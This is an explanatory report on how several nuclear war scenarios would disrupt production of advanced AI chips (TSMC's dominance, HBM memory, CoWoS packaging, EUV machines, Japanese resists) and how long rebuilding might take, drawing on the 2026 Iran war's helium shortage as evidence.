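# How a nuclear war would affect chip supply, the timing of advanced AI and its safety

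## Where advanced AI chips are made and which steps have no substitute

A nuclear war could stop production of the chips that train and run advanced AI, because that production depends on a few factories and suppliers, above all in Taiwan and South Korea. The delay could give researchers more time to make AI safe, but the war could also leave the governments that build it more hostile to each other and less careful.

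Many firms help make these chips. A company, most often Nvidia of California, designs the processor. A factory called a fab then makes it on a wafer, a round slice of silicon. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one working unit, a step called advanced packaging. Other firms sell the fabs machines, chemicals and blank wafers.

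The main AI processors are leading-edge chips, which are logic chips made with the newest processes, roughly 5 nanometres (nm) and below. The nanometre figure names a process generation rather than the size of every feature on the chip. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of these processors. It is a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned 72.3% of the world's foundry revenue, and South Korea's Samsung, in second place, earned 6.5%, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book from Taiwan's government. The government has an interest in promoting Taiwan, but these figures come from the market research firm TrendForce.

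Shares like these show how much of the world's capacity or sales one place holds. They leave out the know-how of experienced engineers and of the suppliers around a fab, which doesn't move to a new site when a company orders a second set of machines. They also don't show which steps depend on a single supplier. The Netherlands accounts for very little AI chip production, but nearly every leading-edge chip depends on machines from one Dutch firm.

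### Why a production share understates dependence

According to I-Connect007, an electronics trade outlet, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators combine two large compute dies (a die is a single chip cut from the wafer) with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), connected using a TSMC packaging method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). The accelerator can't be made if the dies, the memory or the packaging is unavailable.

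Suppose, with invented numbers, that each accelerator needs two good dies and eight memory stacks, and that each month the world can make 200,000 dies and 800,000 stacks and package 100,000 accelerators. Output is then 100,000 accelerators a month, which uses all of that capacity. If a country that makes 60% of the dies stops producing, the remaining 80,000 dies are enough for 40,000 accelerators, so output falls by 60%, the same as the country's share of die production. But if that country also does 95% of the packaging, the remaining plants can package only 5,000 accelerators a month. Output falls by 95%, and 70,000 of the remaining dies go unused each month.

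If every chip needs every step, and each step has just enough capacity to meet demand, then losing a country cuts output by the country's largest share of any single step, not its average share. Several countries can be indispensable at once. If Taiwan did all the packaging and South Korea made all the memory, losing either would stop all chip production.

The rule is too severe over longer periods, because firms hold stocks, some steps have spare capacity, and designers can change which steps a chip needs. Nvidia already sells processors that don't use CoWoS, such as the RTX Pro 6000. Losing a supplier of something each wafer uses up, such as a chemical, cuts output within weeks or months. If a machine maker stops production, the machines already installed keep running for years, so the loss mainly stops growth and repairs.

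### Capacity at the leading edge

The OECD's *The chip landscape* puts Taiwan's capacity for logic chips under 20 nm at 1.55 million wafers a month as of September 2025, compared with 0.84 million for the United States and 0.39 million for China. These figures are in 8-inch equivalents, but advanced fabs use 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so Taiwan's capacity is about 690,000 12-inch wafers a month. The OECD treats its figures by chip type as rough indicators because the data on what each fab can make are incomplete.

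On these figures, American fabs could replace about half of Taiwan's output. They could not do so for AI chips, because "under 20 nm" includes 16, 14, 12, 10 and 7 nm lines, which are several generations old and which no AI company would want for its main processors. The OECD sets a separate boundary at 6 nm, below which a fab needs EUV lithography, the printing of chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. It places AI accelerators on the 3, 4 and 5 nm processes. Taiwan's share is larger under stricter definitions. TrendForce figures from 2023, reported in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, gave Taiwan 68% of world capacity at 16/14 nm and below, but 80% of the capacity that uses EUV. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the island above 90% of "advanced-node" capacity.

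Forecasts show this concentration easing somewhat. *Taiwan at the Core* gives estimates from Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) for shares of capacity at 6 nm and below in 2029: Taiwan 61%, the United States 16%, South Korea 11%, Japan 7%, Ireland 4% and China 1%. ITRI based the forecast on announced construction schedules. Intel and Samsung have already fallen behind on some of theirs, so Taiwan's actual share in 2029 may well be higher.

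Spare capacity at a rival foundry would also help less than it appears to, because chip designers fit each design to one foundry's process and settle most designs one to three years before production. As AI processors moved from 4 nm to 3 nm during late 2025 and 2026, TSMC became practically the only supplier for a time, although Samsung had its own 3 nm process. Fabs can't easily switch to another type of chip either, so a Korean memory fab can't fill in for a Taiwanese logic fab. By the OECD's count, 96% of the 48 fabs that can make logic chips under 20 nm make nothing else, and more than 88% of the fabs for ordinary memory chips make only those.

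### Know-how

Patel and colleagues report that more than 90% of TSMC's capacity and 87% of its more than 83,000 employees are in Taiwan. The company also develops its new processes there, at a research centre for nearly 7,000 people, and starts volume production of each one in Taiwan before making it in any other country.

A foundry depends on its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Raising the yield takes engineers who have seen the fault before and suppliers who can come the same day. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down. Cliff Hou, one of TSMC's chief operating officers, credits the company's success to a "one-hour" ecosystem, in which it can get anything it needs within the hour. Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters, hosts 189 semiconductor companies, and no two TSMC fabs in Taiwan are more than three hours apart by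 car.

Such people are scarce enough to limit how many fabs TSMC can start at once. In 2025, the company was reportedly discussing a fab in the United Arab Emirates. One objection was that it might hurt the Arizona project, because only so many Taiwanese engineers could go abroad to launch a plant. TSMC had already blamed a delay at its first Arizona fab on a lack of workers who could install the equipment, and planned to bring in workers from Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

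In October 2024, however, the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that the process had by then run in Taiwan for more than two years, so engineers had already tuned it, and that Arizona began mostly with small chips of around 100 square millimetres. Nvidia's largest chips, which TSMC was making in Tainan, cover close to 800 square millimetres, and a defect is far more likely to ruin a large chip than a small one. The result is therefore good evidence that TSMC can reproduce a mature process overseas with support from its Taiwanese organisation. Nobody has yet tested whether Arizona could keep improving, or even keep running, without that support.

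### The steps that hold up everything else

**High-bandwidth memory.** SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the HBM in AI processors. South Korea also leads in memory generally. The OECD puts its capacity for DRAM (working memory) and flash storage at 4.58 million wafers a month, against 2.37 million for China and 2.21 million for Japan. These figures are only a loose guide to HBM, which is a small and difficult part of the DRAM business. Micron treats Taiwan as a core base for its HBM and bought another fab there in January 2026. Its output should rise from about 55,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 85,000 in 2026. TSMC also makes base dies, the logic layer at the bottom of an HBM stack. A customer who switched from a Korean supplier to Micron would therefore still depend on East Asia, and Micron has delayed the opening of its first New York fab from 2028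 to late 2030.

**Advanced packaging.** In December 2025 all of TSMC's advanced packaging plants were in Taiwan, according to *Taiwan at the Core*. Ordinary packaging is much more widely spread, with Taiwan at 49% of the world market in 2024 and large firms in China and the United States, but ordinary plants can't do CoWoS. Two substitutes are under construction in Arizona. The American firm Amkor is building one in partnership with TSMC and has moved its expected start from 2027 to 2028. TSMC broke ground on the other in spring 2026 and aims to have CoWoS running there before 2029, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026). Until one of them opens, packaging is the step in making AI chips that depends most on Taiwan.

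**EUV machines.** ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the mirrors that steer their light come from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT. The only substitute in use is the older deep-ultraviolet lithography, with which a fab can reach smaller features by exposing the same layer several times. SMIC, China's largest foundry, uses this method because it has no access to EUV, which keeps its yields lower and its costs higher. If ASML were lost, fabs that already own its machines could keep running at least until they needed parts or service, but no one could build new leading-edge fabs.

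**Japanese materials.** Photoresists are the light-sensitive coatings onto which the chip pattern is printed. Four Japanese suppliers, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm Electronic Materials, hold about three quarters of the market for high-end resists and a near-monopoly on EUV resists. Every wafer consumes resist, so an interruption would affect fabs as soon as their stocks ran out, and they would have almost no other source for the EUV grades. The supply of blank wafers is a little safer. Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco lead that market alongside Taiwan's GlobalWafers, which has raised its planned investment in the United States to about $7.5 billion.

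Some steps depend on American companies. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and together they have about 35% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Taiwan's fabs are among the biggest buyers of American tools. Because Taiwan and the United States supply each other, a fab in Taiwan that survived a war in working order could still lack parts.

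### How far production had spread by December 2026

TSMC's campus in Phoenix, Arizona, is the largest attempt to move leading-edge chip production out of Taiwan. The company announced it in 2020, and it reached volume production in late 2024. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) cites Apple's statement that the first fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. TSMC also makes Blackwell wafers for Nvidia there. The dates below come from GeekRadar and the Phoenix Business Journal, which both draw on TSMC's statements.

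| Plant in Phoenix | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First fab | High-volume production on a 4 nm process since late 2024 |
| Second fab | Structure complete since 2025; volume production at 3 nm planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | Volume production at 2 nm and on A16, the next process after it, planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Early work since spring 2026 |
| Fifth fab | Construction began on 4 December 2026; no production date |
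| Advanced packaging plant | Early construction; CoWoS planned before 2029 |

TSMC has pledged to invest $265 billion in Arizona, although President Trump announced a total of $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, spoke there of an additional $100 billion, which Trump added to the $265 billion already pledged. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) also reported it as a new commitment. But a TSMC spokesperson said it was the same $100 billion Wei had mentioned on the July earnings call, and the company wrote that its official investment in Arizona "remains US$265 billion" (Reuters, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). In July, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) had already counted that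 $100 billion towards a total of $265 billion and 12 facilities. A White House official stood by the higher figure when Reuters asked, but TSMC's total is the one to use because the money is TSMC's.

Even with this much construction, Taiwan's share of TSMC's advanced capacity is likely to fall slowly. In January 2026 Taiwan's economics ministry estimated that the island would still hold about 85% of that capacity in 2030 and about 80% in 2036. Those estimates assumed that TSMC would invest $165 billion in the United States and did not include the July pledge, which may lower the 2036 figure. The pledge is unlikely to change the 2030 figure much, because fabs that TSMC had not begun building by mid-2026 will probably add little output by then.

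TSMC's Arizona fab also relied largely on materials and engineering from Asia when Patel and colleagues looked at the campus in late 2025, and most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not yet set up there. The local replacements had early problems. In Taiwan TSMC runs its own gas systems, but in Phoenix it buys the service from Linde, an industrial gas company, and an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. Finished wafers that need CoWoS are flown to Taiwan to be packaged with memory. As in the earlier example, dies from Phoenix therefore add to the supply of dies but not to the number of accelerators that could be finished if Taiwan were gone.

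Samsung and Intel make leading-edge chips independently of TSMC. Both brought 2 nm chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Intel makes its version, 18A, in Arizona and runs a 3 nm process in Ireland. Samsung's 2 nm capacity should end up mainly in Texas. But those first chips were a laptop processor and a phone processor that the companies designed themselves, and Samsung has had trouble keeping its 2 nm yields steady. Both companies have also delayed fabs in the United States. Samsung first promised output from its fab in Taylor, Texas, for 2024, then moved full-scale production to 2025. Intel has delayed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030 and told local media in July 2025 that it might cancel the project if it found no more customers. Construction there was still going on in June 2026, according to the Congressional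 Research Service. Intel's obstacle is partly commercial, because few outside firms have designed advanced chips for its process.

Japan produces chipmaking materials and is trying to rebuild its chip manufacturing. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto has made older kinds of chips since 2024, and the company is building a second next to it that the Congressional Research Service classes as leading-edge. It is unclear how advanced the second plant will be, because *Taiwan at the Core* gives 3 nm in one chapter and 6 to 7 nm later on. The Japanese firm Rapidus plans to make 2 nm chips. ITRI forecasts that it will have 16% of the world's 2 nm capacity in 2029, though Rapidus has no record of mass production.

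China's most advanced chipmaking is weak, but it depends less on neighbouring countries than other countries' does. ITRI forecasts that SMIC will have 3% of world capacity at 4 to 6 nm in 2029, all of it without EUV. Chinese designers make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, an AI server that competes with Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 system, links 384 of Huawei's own Ascend processors. China also has the second-largest capacity for ordinary memory and several of the world's biggest packaging firms. Its toolmakers grew by more than half in 2024, but sold only 3.5% of the world's chipmaking equipment that year. China has more of the supply chain at home than any other country, but accepts poorer yields than the others to achieve this.

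## What different nuclear wars would do to chip production

Four kinds of war cover most of the possibilities. In case A, China and the United States fight over Taiwan and use a few nuclear weapons in the region. In case B, a war in Korea turns nuclear. In case C, India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war, thousands of kilometres from any leading-edge fab. In case D, the United States and Russia, possibly joined by China, fight a general nuclear war that strikes many cities and industries. Whatever happened to chip production, the main harm would be the deaths. Any of these wars could kill hundreds of thousands of people or many millions, and some could cause famine far from the fighting.

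### How a war stops a fab

Blast and fire do their damage within kilometres of a nuclear explosion. A fab can also stop without visible damage, because its machines position patterns to within a few nanometres and its clean rooms have to keep out almost all dust. Earthquakes give some idea of how fabs recover from shaking alone. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and reported no damage to its EUV machines. The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 did more harm to Renesas's car-chip plant at Naka. The plant stopped production for almost three months and needed about six months to regain its earlier output, even though customers and suppliers sent up to 2,500 people a day to help. Much of that help would not come after a nuclear attack. Replacing a fab that burns down takes years.

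Fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions near the ground, would keep people away from some plants that were still standing. Its radiation drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so it falls to about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks. Most plants would therefore lose weeks or months of work to fallout rather than years.

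A power outage affects a whole region, but grid operators can usually restore electricity within days or weeks. A fab takes longer to recover because a sudden stop ruins partly finished wafers and engineers have to check every machine. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, lost power during a winter storm in February 2021 and took more than a month to return to normal. Samsung estimated that the outage damaged about 71,000 wafers.

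A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can black out a much larger area without blast damage on the ground. Its gamma rays knock electrons off air molecules, and the moving electrons give off an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. A slower pulse follows as the explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The slower pulse drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the large transformers connected to them. An American test 400 km above the Pacific in 1962 put out some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away.

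Experts disagree about what such a pulse would do to a modern grid. A commission set up by the US Congress warned in 2008 that much of the country could be without power for months or longer. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, found in 2019 that regional blackouts were more likely and that few large transformers would fail. If many did fail, blackouts could be prolonged, because manufacturers build these transformers to order and a replacement can take a year or more. There is also little public evidence on how the pulse would affect the machines inside a fab.

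A nuclear war can cut off imported materials and machine servicing for fabs around the world. A fab in a country at peace has to stop if its photoresist comes from a country at war and its stocks run out. This is one of the easier losses to reverse, because deliveries can restart once shipping resumes if the supplier's plant still exists.

A war in Taiwan could kill TSMC engineers whose tacit knowledge no other company has, and that loss would be permanent. TSMC's fabs abroad would also lose their help. Engineers who fled could work elsewhere, though they would be more useful to a new employer as whole teams than as individuals.

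Production can also stop because nobody can pay for the chips. Transformer's spring 2026 article *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* describes how a distant war could cause this. Expensive energy raises inflation, central banks raise interest rates, and lenders pull back from AI companies that need ever more cash. A financial collapse would be global but would leave the machines intact, so production could recover. However, a chipmaker that can't pay its engineers for a year or two will lose many of them.

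### What happened to chips in the 2026 Iran war

No nuclear weapon has ever struck a country with a modern chip industry, so the evidence comes from smaller disruptions. The most useful example is the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began at the end of February 2026 and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) estimated that the closure had cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a third of its helium. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get around 30 to 40% of their electricity from gas. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas.

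Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, still expected chip production to continue, because chipmakers can afford to pay more for electricity than other users. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price, this cost about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of the company's revenue. More than half of TSMC's revenue is operating profit, so it would still make money if its electricity cost ten times as much.

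Helium looked like the bigger danger for Taiwan. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's gas plant, and the operator said repairs would take years and the damage would cut annual helium exports by 14% (Fortune, 2026).

The forecast proved right. Ten weeks into the war, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production. The foundry GlobalFoundries expected securing supplies to cost it about half a percentage point of margin each quarter. By late June the spot price of helium had more than doubled, but chip plants had kept operating at pace, according to *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru).

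Fighting resumed in July, but TSMC's third-quarter revenue was still 50.9% higher than a year earlier and its net profit 68.7% higher, according to Times of Oman's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). Revenue depends on prices as well as the number of wafers, so these figures can't rule out small losses of output, but a serious shortage would have been hard to miss. In November a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had still not heard of any company closing a plant. The article put the loss at about 30% of the world's helium. That may have been too high by then, since tankers had resumed carrying Qatari gas through the strait in September, according to MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026).

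Money was only part of the explanation. Hutcheson notes that TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses and keeps large stocks. Petroni and Orru cite an estimate from the credit rating firm Moody's that underground caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as Wang reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026).

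Something similar had happened with neon in 2022. Fabs use neon in the lasers of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, and two Ukrainian companies that made about half of the world's chip-grade supply stopped production after Russia invaded. Prices rose several-fold, but fabs used their stocks, recycled more and found other sellers, and no major chipmaker is known to have shut down for lack of neon. The shortage led South Korea to look for more suppliers and pursue production at home, according to EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Those steps may have helped the country in 2026.

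Data centres in the Gulf suffered more damage than fabs did. In early March, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon needed months to repair them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. The strikes had little effect on the world's supply of AI computing because these were ordinary cloud facilities rather than AI data centres, but they showed that an attacker may target data centres.

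### Why outbidding other buyers has limits

Chipmakers can get more helium by paying more than other buyers, but this doesn't increase the total supply. They use about a quarter of the world's helium, or 25 of every 100 units. If a third of the supply disappears, 67 units remain. Chipmakers can still buy the 25 they need, which leaves everyone else with 42 instead of 75, a cut of 44%. If 80% disappears, only 20 units remain, and chipmakers are short by a fifth even if they buy all of it. AI chipmakers could then outbid makers of cheaper chips, but they would also run short if supply fell far enough.

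Even when enough helium exists, its owners may refuse to sell. Russia put temporary controls on helium exports in April 2026 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). In July China banned helium exports altogether, which its commerce ministry said was to ensure domestic supply (MOFCOM, 2026). China exports so little helium that an economist quoted by AP (2026) expected no large effect on the rest of the world. But China had already restricted exports of fuel, fertilisers and sulphuric acid, as Baptista reported for Reuters. Governments that restrict exports in a shortage like this one would probably restrict them far more after a nuclear war.

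Buying abroad also takes ships, ports, insurers, working banks and a currency the seller expects to be able to spend. All of these still existed in 2026. The United States could replace Qatar's helium because it was fighting overseas, with its own gas plants and ports intact, and because it wanted Taiwan's fabs to keep running. In a general nuclear war, it would be under attack itself. Epoch AI likewise warned that a much wider war could change the result of its forecast in ways it had not modelled.

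### Case A: a limited nuclear war over Taiwan

Taiwan would suffer every kind of damage at once. Even if no explosion came near a fab, the fighting would stop shipments of fuel and chemicals, the grid would probably fail in places, and staff would leave work to protect their families. Leading-edge production there would almost certainly stop within days or weeks, and a conventional war could have the same effect.

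Much of the supply chain elsewhere would survive, including ASML in the Netherlands, the American toolmakers, TSMC's fabs in Arizona, and Intel. South Korea's memory fabs would also survive if the war did not spread there. But the world could finish very few of its main AI processors, because the plants that package them are in Taiwan and the substitutes in Arizona are not yet complete. Intel and Samsung have their own packaging methods, but designers would have to rework their products to use them. Existing data centres in the United States and Europe would continue running, so the AI companies would keep nearly all their current computing power, or compute, but lose most of their supply of new chips.

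People often argue that Taiwan's fabs would be useless to whoever won the war because the winner couldn't run the machines. They expect that the engineers would flee, materials would stop arriving, and, if China took the island, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would stop selling it parts, software and service.

This argument is convincing for the leading-edge lines, at least for the first years. They need EUV machines that only ASML can service and resists that come almost entirely from Japan, and China's own toolmakers have nothing that could replace the machines. The argument is weaker for older lines, which use deep-ultraviolet machines. SMIC has long experience of running these, and China could take parts from some to repair others. Many engineers would also stay, because tens of thousands of people and their families can't easily leave an island during a war. China might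 well get some older production going again, though this would add little to its supply of AI chips.

If Taiwan and its allies won, the same suppliers would have good reason to return. The fabs would then be out of use because of physical damage, lost staff and a broken grid, which money and outside help could partly fix. So "whoever won" is too strong. Nuclear weapons do strengthen the argument whichever side won, since they could destroy buildings that a blockade would leave standing and cause fallout that would drive more people away.

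We can be very confident that leading-edge production in Taiwan would stop, and fairly confident that the world would make few AI accelerators for at least a year. Any estimate of how many fabs could still be repaired is close to a guess. If the war spread to Japan or South Korea, it would also cut off supplies of resists or memory, and the surviving fabs in Arizona would then face shortages too.

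### Case B: a nuclear war in Korea

The main loss here would be memory. Micron, the main HBM supplier outside South Korea, had about a fifth of the market in 2025. If the South Korean plants stopped and nothing else changed, Micron could supply enough HBM for only about a fifth of the accelerators the world had been making. TSMC could keep making processors, but there would be no HBM for most of them.

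Designers could ease the shortage a little by giving each processor less memory. They could also use ordinary graphics memory, as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 does, but South Korean firms make much of that too. The shortage would spread to the ordinary memory that every server and phone needs, so AI companies would have to bid against the whole electronics industry. They would probably get much of the memory they bid for, as chipmakers did with helium, because it would still exist and its makers would still want to sell it.

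Such a war might damage some fabs far more than others. North Korea has far fewer weapons than the major nuclear powers, so some plants could escape blast damage completely. But about half of South Korea's people live in the capital region, near the northern border, and an attack there could kill or displace a large share of the country's engineers. South Korea also imports nearly all of its fuel, and few shipowners would send tankers there during a nuclear war. A long stoppage therefore seems likely even if most of the buildings survived, although no past war is similar enough to test this.

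If the war reached Japan, where many American forces are based, it could interrupt the supply of photoresists and blank wafers. Taiwan's fabs would then also have to stop once their stocks ran out, and the world would lose almost all production of leading-edge chips, not just memory chips.

### Case C: a nuclear war between India and Pakistan

A war in South Asia would not physically damage any leading-edge fab. It would delay new products by killing many chip designers, about a fifth of whom are in India by a common industry estimate. Smoke is the greater danger to production. Robock and Xia (2025), in *India and Pakistan Remind Us We Need to Stop the Risk*, describe how smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, and damage harvests worldwide for five years or more. They estimate that one to two billion people could starve within two years.

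That estimate assumes that countries have used up their stored food, that trade has halted, and that farmers carry on as before. The trade assumption matters as much for chips as for famine. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan import more than half of their calories and almost all of their fuel. If exporters kept their grain and gas, these governments would have to decide who received the remaining electricity and fuel. Epoch AI suspects that fabs would come first among industrial customers in an ordinary energy crisis. In a famine, they would also be competing with water pumps, cold stores, fertiliser plants and homes. Even an undamaged fab could have no resist, too little power, and staff who spent their days looking for food.

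Trade might shrink rather than stop. Governments often restrict food exports when prices rise, as India did with wheat in 2022, but they seldom all do so at once or for long. If trade continued, Taiwan would have a strong reason to keep its fabs running, because chips are among the few things it could exchange for grain. Chip output would then suffer mainly because energy was expensive and lenders no longer wanted to fund data centres.

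Scientists also disagree about how the smoke would affect the climate. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated in 2018 that the fires in such a war would lift too little soot into the stratosphere to cause lasting global cooling. The effect on chips could therefore range from a recession to a stoppage of several years, and forecasts are least reliable for this case.

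### Case D: a general nuclear war

A war between the United States and Russia would destroy or disable factories, ports and power grids across North America, Russia and much of Europe. Electromagnetic pulses could black out regions that were not hit directly. American chip designers, toolmakers and fabs would be in a country under attack, and ASML and Zeiss are both in NATO countries. If China took part, or if either side attacked American allies in Asia, the fabs of East Asia would be at risk too. If those fabs escaped, they would face the same problems as in a severe version of the South Asian case, and many of the companies that service their machines would no longer exist.

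Robock and Xia estimate that more than six billion people could die in the two years after such a war, most of them from famine. Reisner's group did not model a war of this size, but if its doubts about how much soot rises also apply here, the cooling could be much weaker and shorter. The cooling depends on how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and nobody can settle that by experiment.

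At the severe end, chipmaking would stop for the foreseeable future. Survivors would need nearly all their labour, fuel and transport to find food, and cold, dry weather would reduce hydroelectric power. Most of the people who know how to run a leading-edge fab would be dead, even in countries that no weapon had struck. At the mild end, which places were destroyed would matter more than the weather. Countries outside the war could feed their people, restore trade with each other and perhaps restart older fabs. They still couldn't make leading-edge chips for long without machines, parts and materials from the United States, Europe and Japan, and a general war would very probably cut off supplies from at least one of them.

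Leading-edge production would therefore stop under either set of findings, so this is the easiest case to forecast for the first year. Everything after that is uncertain. Some existing AI chips would survive in data centres outside the countries under attack, and people could recover others from damaged data centres. Running many of them together would need steady power, which would be scarce for a long time.

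For the first year after each war, these are the likeliest results:

| | Logic | Memory | Advanced packaging | Chipmaking equipment | Existing data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Taiwan** | Most leading-edge output stops; Arizona, Intel and Samsung continue if materials arrive | South Korea continues if the war doesn't spread; Micron loses its output in Taiwan | Almost all CoWoS capacity lost | Mostly survives | Mostly survive outside the war zone |
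| **B: Korea** | TSMC continues unless Japanese materials stop; Samsung's Korean output stops | Most HBM lost; Micron continues | Survives, but lacks memory to package | Mostly survives | Mostly survive outside Korea |
| **C: India and Pakistan** | Fabs undamaged; output falls a little or stops, depending on trade | Same as logic | Same as logic | Plants undamaged; deliveries depend on trade | Survive outside South Asia; power and funding may run short |
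| **D: general war** | Leading-edge output stops | HBM output stops or nearly stops | Stops or nearly stops | Supply from the United States and Europe mostly lost | Many destroyed or without power; some survive elsewhere |

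## How long it would take to rebuild chip production

Published estimates of the time needed to replace Taiwan's chip industry range from 20 months to several decades, partly because they are for different levels of recovery. The easiest is making some AI chips again, which could be done with one working fab, a supply of memory and a packaging plant. Returning to the pre-war volume would take much more of all three. Reaching the level the industry would have reached without the war would be harder still, because output would have kept growing quickly.

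Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that chip output doubled every year before the war and takes three years to return to its prewar level. Without the war, output would have grown eightfold in those three years. The industry would remain three years behind unless it then grew faster than it did before the war.

### What the estimates assume

The shortest estimate is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this figure to a report but doesn't say what the report assumed. Other firms could plausibly match TSMC's technology in that time, since Samsung and Intel already sell 2 nm chips. Replacing TSMC's output would take much longer, because building even one new fab in the United States usually takes more than 20 months.

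In *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build and equip enough fabs to offset the loss of Taiwan. They call their assumptions about machines, permits and labour optimistic, and warn elsewhere that training a workforce for a fab might take a generation. The study grew out of a war game in which China cut off Taiwan's fuel, so there was no bombing and suppliers outside Taiwan were unharmed. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* gives three to five years for one advanced fab, if labour, materials and equipment are available.

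Two longer estimates date from 2022. Eric Breckenfeld, then at the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, said losing Taiwan would leave the industry "a decade behind, at least". He thought new fabs could open within a few years, but without Taiwanese engineers nobody would know how to get good yields from them. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, predicted that world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. He argued that Samsung and Intel also rely on Taiwanese materials and parts, so their fabs would stop too, and that replacing those inputs would take years.

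Patel and colleagues write that restoring production of advanced logic chips "from zero" would take decades. "From zero" means that no fab anywhere still makes such chips, which is close to case D and much worse than losing Taiwan alone.

Who and what survives can therefore explain most of the range. Rebuilding would take a few years if engineers, toolmakers and suppliers all survive, about a decade if the engineers are gone, and longer if surviving fabs also lack Taiwanese inputs. But the longer figures are experts' impressions with no published calculation behind them, and the two from 2022 are partly out of date. TSMC had no leading-edge fab running abroad then, but roughly 11,000 of its staff now work outside Taiwan, some of them at its fab in Phoenix.

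Long estimates also tend to be based on how hard it has been to catch up with TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects the United States to rely on Taiwan for decades, partly because rivals with billions of dollars have failed to catch up. But TSMC kept improving while those rivals tried, and after a war in Taiwan they would only have to reach the level it had attained when it stopped.

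### Rebuilding step by step

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix is the best example of leading-edge production starting in a new country. The city's mayor went to Taiwan to pitch for it in 2019, according to the Arizona Technology Council's *TSMC announced its Arizona microchip factory 3 years ago*. TSMC announced the fab in May 2020 and meant to finish it by 2024, according to TIME's *Taiwanese Chipmaker Plans to Build $12 Billion Factory in Arizona* (2020). Construction began in April 2021, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, and TSMC celebrated the arrival of the first machines in December 2022. TSMC says volume production began in late 2024. *Epilogue* (2026), part of a case study of Arizona's chip industry, reports only test production that year and says high-volume production began in early 2025.

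The project took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, in a country at peace and with a healthy parent company.

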